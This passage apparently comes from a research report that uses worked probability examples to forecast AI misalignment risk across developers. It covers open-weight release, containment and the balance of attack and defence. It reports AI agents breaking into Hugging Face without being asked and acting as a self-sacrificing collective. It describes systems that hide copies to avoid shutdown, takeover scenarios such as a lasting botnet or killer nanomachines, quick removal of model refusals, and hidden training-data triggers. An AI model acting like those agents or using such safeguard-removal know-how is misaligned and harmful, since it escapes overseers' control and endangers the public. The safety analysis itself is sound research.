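The systems covered by the difficulty premise may be much more capable than today's models and may take longer to copy. They will probably need far more compute, which would exclude developers that can't get enough advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has already delayed releases for this reason. By the site's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chip can run models up to 25 times as fast as the alternative Huawei is preparing.

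AI that does AI research could also help the leader pull away. Suppose a company is four months ahead when its systems become good enough to triple its speed of research. In the four months before its rival has equally good systems, the company makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it is still four months behind, but the gap in capability is three times as large. If the rival has fewer chips to run its research systems on, it speeds up less and the lag grows.

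Some developers may be falling further behind Anthropic. scaling01 estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's index have been rising by 25 points a year, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18, which makes its advantage much smaller.

The lag may also be getting shorter. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into three eras and find that the time open models took to catch up with the first leading closed model roughly halved from each era to the next, to about five or six months in the current one. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on the choice of models and tests. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag had instead been growing since January 2025.

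Developers that are behind can also use AI, including open models, for research. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 is as good as the best closed models at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. A careful leader may also shorten its own lead, since others can catch up while it pauses improvements to its systems to work on alignment.

A longer lag makes the most careful developer much less likely to fail, if it uses the extra time. If it worked at the reference speed in the earlier example for the whole lag and stopped as soon as others caught up, it would fail 68% of the time with a three-month lag, 39% with nine months and 18% with two years. The least careful developer would fail 95% of the time whenever it caught up, unless it had learned from the leader's alignment work by then.

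## Who counts as the developer once weights are public

If a leading developer publishes its model's weights, a careless developer doesn't have to catch up. It can download the model, change it and start using it within days. The model then has two kinds of developer, the organisation that trained it and whoever modifies and runs a copy. Carlsmith defines alignment by what a system's designers intended, but this doesn't settle who the designer is when one company trains a system and someone else retrains it.

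The modifier's task differs from the trainer's. If the trainer released an aligned model, the modifier only has to keep it aligned. If the released model was misaligned, the modifier would have to find and fix a fault that the trainer missed, usually with less money and fewer staff.

Suppose the most careful developer in the worked example publishes its weights after 12 months of alignment work, when there is still a 32% chance that the model is misaligned. A hundred groups then modify it. None of them can repair a misaligned model, and each has an independent 1% chance of making an aligned one misaligned. A randomly chosen copy has about a 33% chance of being misaligned, and nearly all of that risk existed before the weights were published. But the chance that at least one copy is misaligned is 75%, though it would be lower if the groups tended to make the same mistakes. The risk from a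 typical copy therefore depends mostly on the original developer's care, but the modifiers heavily affect the risk from the worst copy.

### Which safety measures survive release

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards when someone gets around them, ban users and withdraw the model. According to AISI, it permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can share copies and run them on private computers. The company can still take down its own download page, which slows the spread but doesn't affect existing copies.

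AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the measures that remain. Combined with the July 2026 analysis, it gives roughly this picture:

| Safety measure | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, user bans, withdrawal | The trainer can't apply them to private copies |
| Patching | The trainer can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it |
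| Content filters supplied with the model | Anyone can turn them off, though they still help to prevent accidents |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | It stays in the weights, but modifiers can often undo it easily |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | It resists later modification much better |

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for all their users at once.

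Releasing the weights can also make alignment harder to achieve, even if nobody changes them. Practical alignment depends on the inputs a system actually receives, and a company that hosts its own model can limit those inputs, for example by restricting internet access or stopping the model from running unattended for weeks. After release, anyone can give the model any task and any tools, so the same weights could be aligned on the trainer's servers and misaligned on someone else's. To prevent this, the trainer would have to get closer to full alignment.

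### What a modifier needs

Removing a model's refusals takes little data or time. AISI's review found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes could undo the methods then available for making models resist harmful changes. Running a large model is a bigger obstacle. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and a modified copy needs an enormous amount of compute to run at a useful speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. An organisation can rent cloud servers to do this. CAISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it had set up itself.

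Making a model more capable takes much more money and skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the extra training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 raised the model's score from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, so another company with similar resources could have tried the same training. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, discusses how states will train open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons. The least careful modifier may be a small group that can only use the capability it downloaded, or a government that can add to it.

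Few legal duties apply to either. Even Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue CAISI puts at $105 million, is far below the revenue threshold for the main duties in the New York and California laws. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't cover open ones so far.

### Z.ai's safeguards before and after modification

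In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web, the model didn't refuse any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but none of the 10 exploit-building tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to respond mainly to obvious bad intentions, which an attacker can leave unstated. The model also answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, though much more often than the American ones.

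Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model in August, it held back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test it first. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

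Anthropic's tests suggest that Z.ai's extra care improved the version of GLM-5.3 that most people would use but did little to restrain anyone who wanted to modify it. The official version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware. After Anthropic's researchers altered the weights to remove the refusals, the model refused only 6% of the time.

This problem may grow as models improve. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They compared each model's dangerous abilities in biochemistry and hacking before and after removing its safeguards. The difference was larger for larger models, so someone who removes the safeguards from a more capable model gains more dangerous abilities.

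### Misuse and misalignment

These tests don't show whether GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 is aligned. Refusals protect against misuse, in which a model helps a person who wants to do harm. A misaligned model causes harm that its developers didn't intend, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. A model could help with every hacking request and never seek power for itself, or refuse to discuss weapons and still resist being shut down.

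Whether a harm counts as misuse or misalignment depends on who counts as the developer. Suppose a criminal modifies GLM-5.3 to rob banks, and it does. Z.ai didn't intend this, but the criminal did. It makes most sense to treat whoever last shaped the model's objectives as its developer, so this is misuse of an aligned system. A state's cyber weapon would also be aligned if it attacked only the targets it was given. It would be misaligned if it chose its own targets, or hid copies of itself so that its operators couldn't turn it off. The difficulty premise covers only misalignment, although misuse could also do enormous damage.

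SaferAI's results therefore don't measure how likely GLM-5.2 is to be misaligned. They do show how careful Z.ai was about misuse, which is weak evidence of how careful it was about misalignment. Some protections also work against both. A filter that blocks attack code will block it whether a user requested it or the model wrote it on its own initiative, so someone who removes the filter to misuse a model may also make misaligned behaviour more dangerous.

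Most published safety frameworks concentrate on misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that nearly all of them set danger thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model, assesses "loss of control" as a separate risk. Beam's developer ran audits that gave the model opportunities to misbehave, and rated the risk as limited, partly because people could still measure the model's behaviour before release and check afterwards what it had done. Once the weights are public, both checks depend on whoever modifies the model, and they might not test the modified version or keep any records.

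### Misalignment from later training

Someone who modifies a model can also misalign it by accident. Research on *emergent misalignment* has found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this can happen even when the bad examples seem harmless on their own.

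Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of an assistant cheating at minor tasks by exploiting how they were graded. Each example included an instruction to cheat, which developers sometimes add in the hope that the model will cheat only when told to. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, about as often as before. The researchers then mixed the same kind of examples with a larger number of honest answers under an ordinary instruction. This raised the rate to 15.7% when the cheating instruction was present, but did not change it under the ordinary instruction.

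Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example contains both the task and the special instruction, the model can link the cheating to the task, so its behaviour elsewhere is unlikely to change. On their account, honest answers to similar tasks rule out that link, so the model connects the cheating with the instruction instead and misbehaves on other subjects when the instruction appears.

A harmless version of the experiment produced a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German. All the requests came from a user called Michael, and none of the examples contained a German word. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72% of the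 time and everyone else in English.

This matters for modifiers because they often combine data from several sources. A company could train a model on each dataset separately, find nothing wrong, and still get a misaligned model when it used them together. Tests of the finished model could miss the problem unless they happened to include the trigger. The trainer can't check for this before release because it doesn't know what data other people will add.

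The results fall far short of showing that ordinary customisation produces power-seeking AI. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than GLM-5.3, and the researchers measured its written answers to questions, not whether it tried to gain power. They also chose examples of cheating, which a company adapting a model for customer service would have no reason to use. The 1% chance in the earlier calculation is therefore only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for advanced systems.

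Someone who builds an agent on a released model could end up with one that behaves differently from the one the trainer tested, even without changing the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes emergent misalignment in its assessment of severe risks, and also examines how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memories.

Later training can also repair models, as Chen and colleagues' AI agents did with small open ones. Someone who modifies a model carefully might therefore improve on a careless trainer's work, at least where a good test for the problem exists.

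### The case for open weights

Much of what researchers know about these dangers comes from open models. Clarke and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on Qwen and on Google's open Gemma model. Some of AISI's safety research also requires access to weights. Outsiders can look for faults that a trainer missed or preferred not to publish, which matters most when the trainer has few safety researchers. But if they find a serious fault, they can only warn people who already have copies.

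Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise in October 2026, with a flood of reports of critical software flaws. But he thinks the responders' heavy workload is a sign that the system is working.

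Another argument for open weights is that they keep a few companies from controlling AI. Z.ai says that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed companies would otherwise control. AISI lists lower market concentration among the benefits of open models. Users also get a system that its supplier can't change or discontinue. If advanced AI brings real power, concentrating it in three or four companies has its own dangers, even if all their systems are aligned.

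Publishing weights could even reduce misalignment. In the worked example, the least careful developer fails 95% of the time when it aligns its own system. If it used the most careful developer's published weights instead, it would fail about 33% of the time, given the same 1% chance of spoiling them. This benefit depends on careless developers using the open model instead of building their own. Groups that could never have built such a system would add new risk by using it. At present, the developers with the best safety grades keep their most capable models closed, so careless developers can't start from those.

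How much risk a release adds also depends on what is already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* calls this *marginal risk*, the increase in danger beyond what people could already do. Publishing a model no more capable than several existing open ones may add very little. The first open model with a dangerous new ability could add much more, and its trainer can't reverse the release if its estimate of the risk was wrong.

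Some safeguards may survive attempts to remove them. The research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford found that leaving harmful material out of a model's original training data was more than ten times as effective against later harmful training as defences added afterwards, and did not significantly reduce performance. This works well for knowledge that most users don't need, such as how to make a biological weapon. It is harder to see how this approach would prevent power-seeking, since an agent that plans projects and uses computers needs many of the abilities that it would use to gain power.

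Trainers also have options between keeping weights private and giving them to everyone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models, including releasing some weights only to people whose identity has been verified. AISI recommends that auditors modify a model before its release to find out how dangerous it could become. It also suggests releasing models in stages and monitoring how people use them at each stage. Z.ai's two weeks with selected partners was a short version of this. A trainer that found a serious problem during such a stage could still decide not to publish the weights.

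## When one careless developer is enough for catastrophe

A careless developer's misaligned system might cause a local disaster that others bring under control, or a global catastrophe. If a single failure is fatal, a careful laboratory's success doesn't protect anyone from its rivals' systems, so a forecaster should think mainly about the least careful developer. The most careful developer's chances of success matter most if one aligned system is enough to protect everyone.

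The economist Jack Hirshleifer described both possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), an article about goods that everyone in a group shares. In his weakest-link example, people live on a low island and each maintains the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the rest of the wall is. In his best-shot example, several anti-missile batteries around a city fire at one missile. A single hit saves the city, so the outcome depends only on the best shot.

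### How failures combine

In the worked example, the most careful, typical and least careful developers fail to align their systems 32%, 68% and 95% of the time. Suppose all three deploy, and nobody can stop a misaligned system once it is running. Under the weakest-link rule, catastrophe follows if at least one fails, whereas under the best-shot rule all three must fail.

| | Shared difficulty | Independent failures |
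|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 95% | 99% |
| All three fail | 32% | 21% |

If all three developers face the same alignment difficulty, the least careful one fails whenever any other does, so the chance that at least one fails is its own 95%. All three fail only if alignment takes more than 12 months, because only then does the most careful developer fail. The chance of that is 32%. Whether catastrophe takes one failure or all three therefore determines which developer's chance of failure matters.

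Failures could be independent if each company used its own methods and each method had its own hidden flaws. The chance that all three succeed would then be 0.68 × 0.32 × 0.05, or about 1%, and the chance that all three fail would be 0.32 × 0.68 × 0.95, or about 21%. Each extra developer makes it more likely both that at least one fails and that at least one succeeds. The real situation is probably between shared and independent failures, since the companies face much the same technical problem but don't all solve it in the same way. The correlation matters less than the rule, because switching from shared to independent failures changes the results by 4 and 11 percentage points, while switching rules changes them by more than 60.

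### What containment changes

Containment means stopping a misaligned system after deployment, before it causes a catastrophe. Suppose people manage this 90% of the time, independently for each system. Under shared difficulty, the possibilities are:

| Misaligned systems | Chance of this many | Chance that at least one escapes containment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| One | 27% | 10% |
| Two | 36% | 19% |
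| Three | 32% | 27% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. If only the most careful developer existed, the chance would be 3%. Most of the risk therefore comes from the other two. Making the most careful developer infallible would reduce the total only to 16%, while removing the least careful one would reduce it to 10%.

When each misaligned system has only a 10% chance of escaping, no single developer decides the outcome. The risk is close to that 10% multiplied by the expected number of misaligned systems, 1.95. This expected number is the sum of the three failure chances whether or not the failures are correlated, and independent failures also give a risk of about 18%. A forecaster who expects strong containment should consider the average developer's chance of failure and the number of developers.

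Even good containment can fail to prevent catastrophe if there are enough developers. With ten developers as careless as the least careful one, the chance of catastrophe under shared difficulty is 62%. Open weights could make the number of developers much larger than ten.

These figures also depend on containment working or failing independently for each system. If one set of defences always stopped either every misaligned system or none, the risk with three developers would be 9.5%, and adding more careful ones wouldn't increase it. Misaligned systems might help each other, which would make containment harder as their number grew. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group. But those agents came from one company, and it's much less clear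 that systems from rival companies would cooperate this way.

The 90% is only an illustration. People contained the Hugging Face attack, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei thinks a more capable but no worse aligned group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Success at containing today's agents is therefore weak evidence that people could contain later ones. Reducing the risk from the three developers to 1% would require stopping about 99.5% of misaligned systems.

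### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Containment is easier if defending takes little capability compared with attacking. Let *d* be the amount of aligned AI capability needed to hold off one unit of misaligned capability. Suppose the three developers have equally capable systems that start running at about the same time, and the misaligned ones act together against the aligned ones. Under shared difficulty, *d* determines how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe.

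| Value of *d* | What causes a catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All three developers fail | 32% |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | At least two fail | 68% |
| Above 2 | At least one fails | 95% |

The three results are the failure chances of the most careful, typical and least careful developers. If attack is easy, the outcome depends on the least careful developer, because two aligned developers can't hold off one misaligned one. It depends on the most careful developer if defence is easy, since one aligned developer can then hold off two misaligned ones.

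Real developers differ in capability. If the least careful one has only 1% of the total, it can defeat all the others alone only if *d* is above 99. Anyone who judges alignment difficulty for a small and reckless developer is therefore assuming either that attack has an enormous advantage or that the developer won't stay small.

No single value of *d* fits every kind of attack. Fixing a software flaw protects everyone who installs the fix, but an attacker needs only one flaw that someone hasn't fixed. In biology, releasing one engineered pathogen might be enough to cause a catastrophe, while defenders would have to protect billions of people. Aligned systems may also have to obey the law and wait for human approval, which a misaligned system could ignore.

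### Yudkowsky's deadline for the leader

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* assumes that attackers have an overwhelming advantage over defenders. In its main example, a sufficiently intelligent system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. The mixture produces microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Defenders would have no time to respond, so *d* would be practically infinite.

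Yudkowsky also expects more developers to become able to destroy the world, because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He predicts that five others will have this ability two years after the leading developer does, followed by weaker and weaker developers. If all the powerful developers held back, he argues, that would only delay the danger from weaker ones, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

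A careful leader can't solve the problem by aligning a weak system and stopping there, because Yudkowsky argues that another developer would destroy the world six months later. He names Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, because its leaders openly dismissed concerns about AGI safety. He concludes that the leader has to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned AGI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, which he doesn't recommend but uses to show roughly how powerful the leader's system would have to be.

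He argues that no weak, harmless system could do anything on that scale. So the leader would have to align a system that could already kill everyone, and do it on the first try, before the others caught up. He sets a low standard for success and would accept a system that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also doesn't think the problem is impossible, since he guesses that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build an aligned superintelligence in about six months.

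Yudkowsky's argument starts from the danger posed by the least careful developer but ends with a demanding task for the most careful one. In the worked example, suppose aligning a system capable of a pivotal act takes a median of two years instead of six months. If the leader has six months before others catch up, it fails 82% of the time, compared with 32% originally, even though it is just as careful as before.

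If *d* is large but not infinite, the deadline is less strict. Defenders with far more computing power might detect and stop a small developer's system. The leader would then have until the first careless developer became strong enough to beat those defenders. A pivotal act is risky even with an aligned system. Governments would probably treat the destruction of their chips as an attack, and might retaliate before they knew who was responsible or why.

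### Karnofsky's race through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this danger but looks for protection in many smaller measures. In *Racing Through a Minefield*, he compares AI developers to racers competing to be ahead, although one mine could kill them all. He hopes that at every stage the cautious developers together will have enough power to contain the incautious ones. He uses "contain" more broadly than this report does, to include stopping a dangerous system from being deployed at all.

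If cautious developers stopped building AI, they would probably leave the most powerful systems to others. Karnofsky wants cautious developers to align their own systems and then urgently deploy those systems for defence, for example to find and repair security flaws. The developers could publish safety methods while keeping their models' weights secure and some of their capability research secret. They could demonstrate the danger to other companies, and help governments find and stop dangerous projects anywhere in the world.

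Karnofsky thinks all this could be necessary even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. He would still find the situation nerve-wracking if building a safe system took only about 10% more effort than building a dangerous one, because so many developers might not make the extra effort. The premise that alignment is difficult would then be false for a careful developer, but the world could still be in serious danger.

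The leader also has to decide when to deploy. In the earlier timeline, the most careful developer needs 12 months, but the other two deploy at 6 and 6.5 months. If it waits, there is a 95% chance that another developer will have deployed a misaligned system first. If it deploys just before the others, its own chance of failure is 50%. Rushing is much better than waiting if one aligned system can protect everyone, but it achieves nothing if defence can't work, because the least careful developer's failure is fatal anyway.

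Karnofsky's plan depends less on defence than this calculation does, since a government that shuts down a dangerous project doesn't have to defeat the project's AI. But the government has to find the project first. That may be feasible when training a dangerous system takes a huge data centre, but much less so when thousands of people can download the system.

### Outnumbering misaligned systems

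A more optimistic view is that aligned systems will outnumber or outperform misaligned ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants aligned AIs to stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But as thezvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak doesn't expect the current path to achieve this. It would require a limit on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

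This view holds only if an aligned majority exists and *d* is low enough for it to win. In the worked example, nobody has an aligned system in the 32% of cases where alignment takes more than a year, so defensive advantage cannot reduce the risk below 32%. The developers that supply most of the world's AI matter most here, so the typical developer, weighted by how much its systems are used, is a better guide than the least careful one.

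Aligned systems also have to work on defence. A company could align its AI perfectly and still use it almost entirely to write advertisements and accounting software. Defenders may also unknowingly put some misaligned systems in charge of security if those systems can pass every available test.

### What Mythos Preview gave defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic had a chance to use its lead for defence. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets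 Too Good at One Thing*, lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners.

This was much like the defensive deployment Karnofsky recommends. In a passage Romero quotes, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who committed to deploying them safely". In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws to attack other people's systems. It chose to help repair them, which made the world's software safer but did nothing to stop anyone else from building a similar model.

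Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability in August, so defenders had only about four months before a less careful company could do roughly the same thing. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* reports that Anthropic had warned that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems alone, and Mathur writes that Amodei considers this typical of what AI is finding across the industry. Even if Google can repair its browser in four months, many hospitals and small businesses may not have installed the repairs by then.

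Holding back the model also reduced Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news article, reports Amodei saying that Anthropic had planned a wider release for February and delayed it by four months. In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he estimated that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Some of that loss may have been unavoidable. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that Anthropic was also short of computing power, in which case it might have struggled to offer the model to everyone anyway.

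Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to prevent misuse, not because it thought the model was misaligned. But repairing a flaw stops both criminals and misaligned AIs from exploiting it. If repairs like these halved each misaligned system's chance of escaping containment, from 10% to 5%, the risk in the three-developer example would fall from 18% to 9%. A careful leading developer can in this way reduce the danger from other companies' failures without persuading them to change anything.

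### Six weeks of delay

Anthropic has also slowed its own development. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had told investors in October that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

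The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modelled how much Anthropic's postponement of one training run will delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the postponement, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

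The six weeks may still be useful to Anthropic, which can spend them all on alignment and security. If the most careful developer in the worked example had 13.5 months instead of 12, its chance of failure would fall from 32% to 29%. But the least careful developer would be no more careful, so the chance that at least one developer fails would stay at 95%. The delay therefore helps most if the outcome depends on the leader and hardly at all if it depends on the least careful developer.

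Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Lifland expects this to achieve more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research. In that case, he estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a rule would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

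Outsiders can't easily check any of Anthropic's voluntary measures. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as capability research during the 14 days. Competitors have little reason to slow down in response to a pause they can't verify.

Anthropic has argued that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve little. Such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) but would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing. Amodei hopes instead to influence competitors by staying near the front. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become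 much more interested in the practice.

If such pressure raised the least careful developer's budget from half a month to three months, the chance that at least one developer fails would drop from 95% to 68%, far more than Anthropic could gain from its own six weeks. But the companies most likely to respond compete for the same recruits and are probably not the most careless. thezvi adds that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

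### Slowing down together

A coordinated slowdown could give the least careful developer more time too. Suppose all three developers in the worked example get an extra year and use it for alignment. Their chances of failure fall to 18%, 27% and 31%, so under shared difficulty the chance that at least one fails drops from 95% to 31%. If the least careful developer spends the year on something else, that chance stays at 95%. An agreement that only limits speed may therefore do little to reduce the risk from the least careful developer, unless it also requires alignment work and someone checks that it happens.

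In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about preparing for this. As thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for the ability to slow AI development if necessary, which would take cooperation between companies and eventually between governments. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Thezvi supports the letter because he thinks it will be too late to coordinate if nobody prepares in advance.

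In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that governments should prepare, but are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want to avoid rules that systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A slowdown that only careful companies obeyed would put those companies at a disadvantage, and could let a careless one take the lead.

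Amodei would begin by placing outside evaluators in each company, with almost the same access as employees, so that others can trust the company's commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

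The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (not the Plan A in Greenblatt's scale) would postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with elaborate measures to prevent cheating. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. This is a serious reason to doubt that the plan will happen, but not that it would reduce the risk if it did.

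Lifland argues that the plan has to be this ambitious because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the lead, while trying to slow China down.

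The United States may have more room to slow down alone than its current lead suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. If American companies slowed down or held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. A single American company has less room to slow down alone, because its domestic rivals are closer behind than Chinese companies and have more chips. A national slowdown might therefore provide the extra year Amodei wants, even without an agreement with China, but it would fall well short of the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

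## How to name the developer in a forecast

A forecaster could reasonably judge alignment difficulty for the most careful developer, a typical one, the least careful one, or whichever deploys first. Readers can use the forecast only if they know which developer it is for. Most published estimates of the difficulty premise come without this information.

### What published forecasts leave out

Carlsmith gives the premise a 40% probability without specifying which developers he means. In a shorter version of his argument, he lowers this to 35% because that version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and he thinks a misaligned system is less likely to be attractive to deploy without those incentives. His estimate therefore depends on developers' circumstances. He admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market and encourages others to write more precise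 ones.

Reviewers of his report had the same problem. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* used almost exactly Carlsmith's words to ask them for the probability of the premise, and mentioned no people except the "relevant decision-makers" who might not know about the misalignment. Eleven reviewers gave probabilities, which ranged from 0.1% to 95% with a median of 65%.

Much of this range reflects real disagreement about the technical problem. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave only 15%. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he points out that some failures are much less natural than others. Anyone could make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers would do that by accident. He thinks it's still an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a crashing plane.

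Garfinkel's comparison assumes a manufacturer that uses normal methods, so his 15% is probably closest to an estimate for a typical developer. He considers less typical developers when he summarises the argument about deployment, noting that as more groups decide independently whether to use a risky system, it becomes more likely that one of them will misjudge the risk or have extreme preferences.

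Another reviewer, who gave 75%, objected that the premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular system will go wrong. The reviewer argued that lasting safety depends on no developer deploying one that will, which is much harder to achieve. Carlsmith replied that his report could have emphasised this more.

Nate Soares comes closest to naming a developer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives 95% for the version of the premise in Carlsmith's shorter argument. He expects alignment to take longer than the time between the first team having a sufficiently capable AGI and someone else deploying one, though he doesn't expect it to be extraordinarily difficult. His reasoning describes the leading developer, whose safety budget is limited by its lead. His 95% matches a budget of half a month in the worked example.

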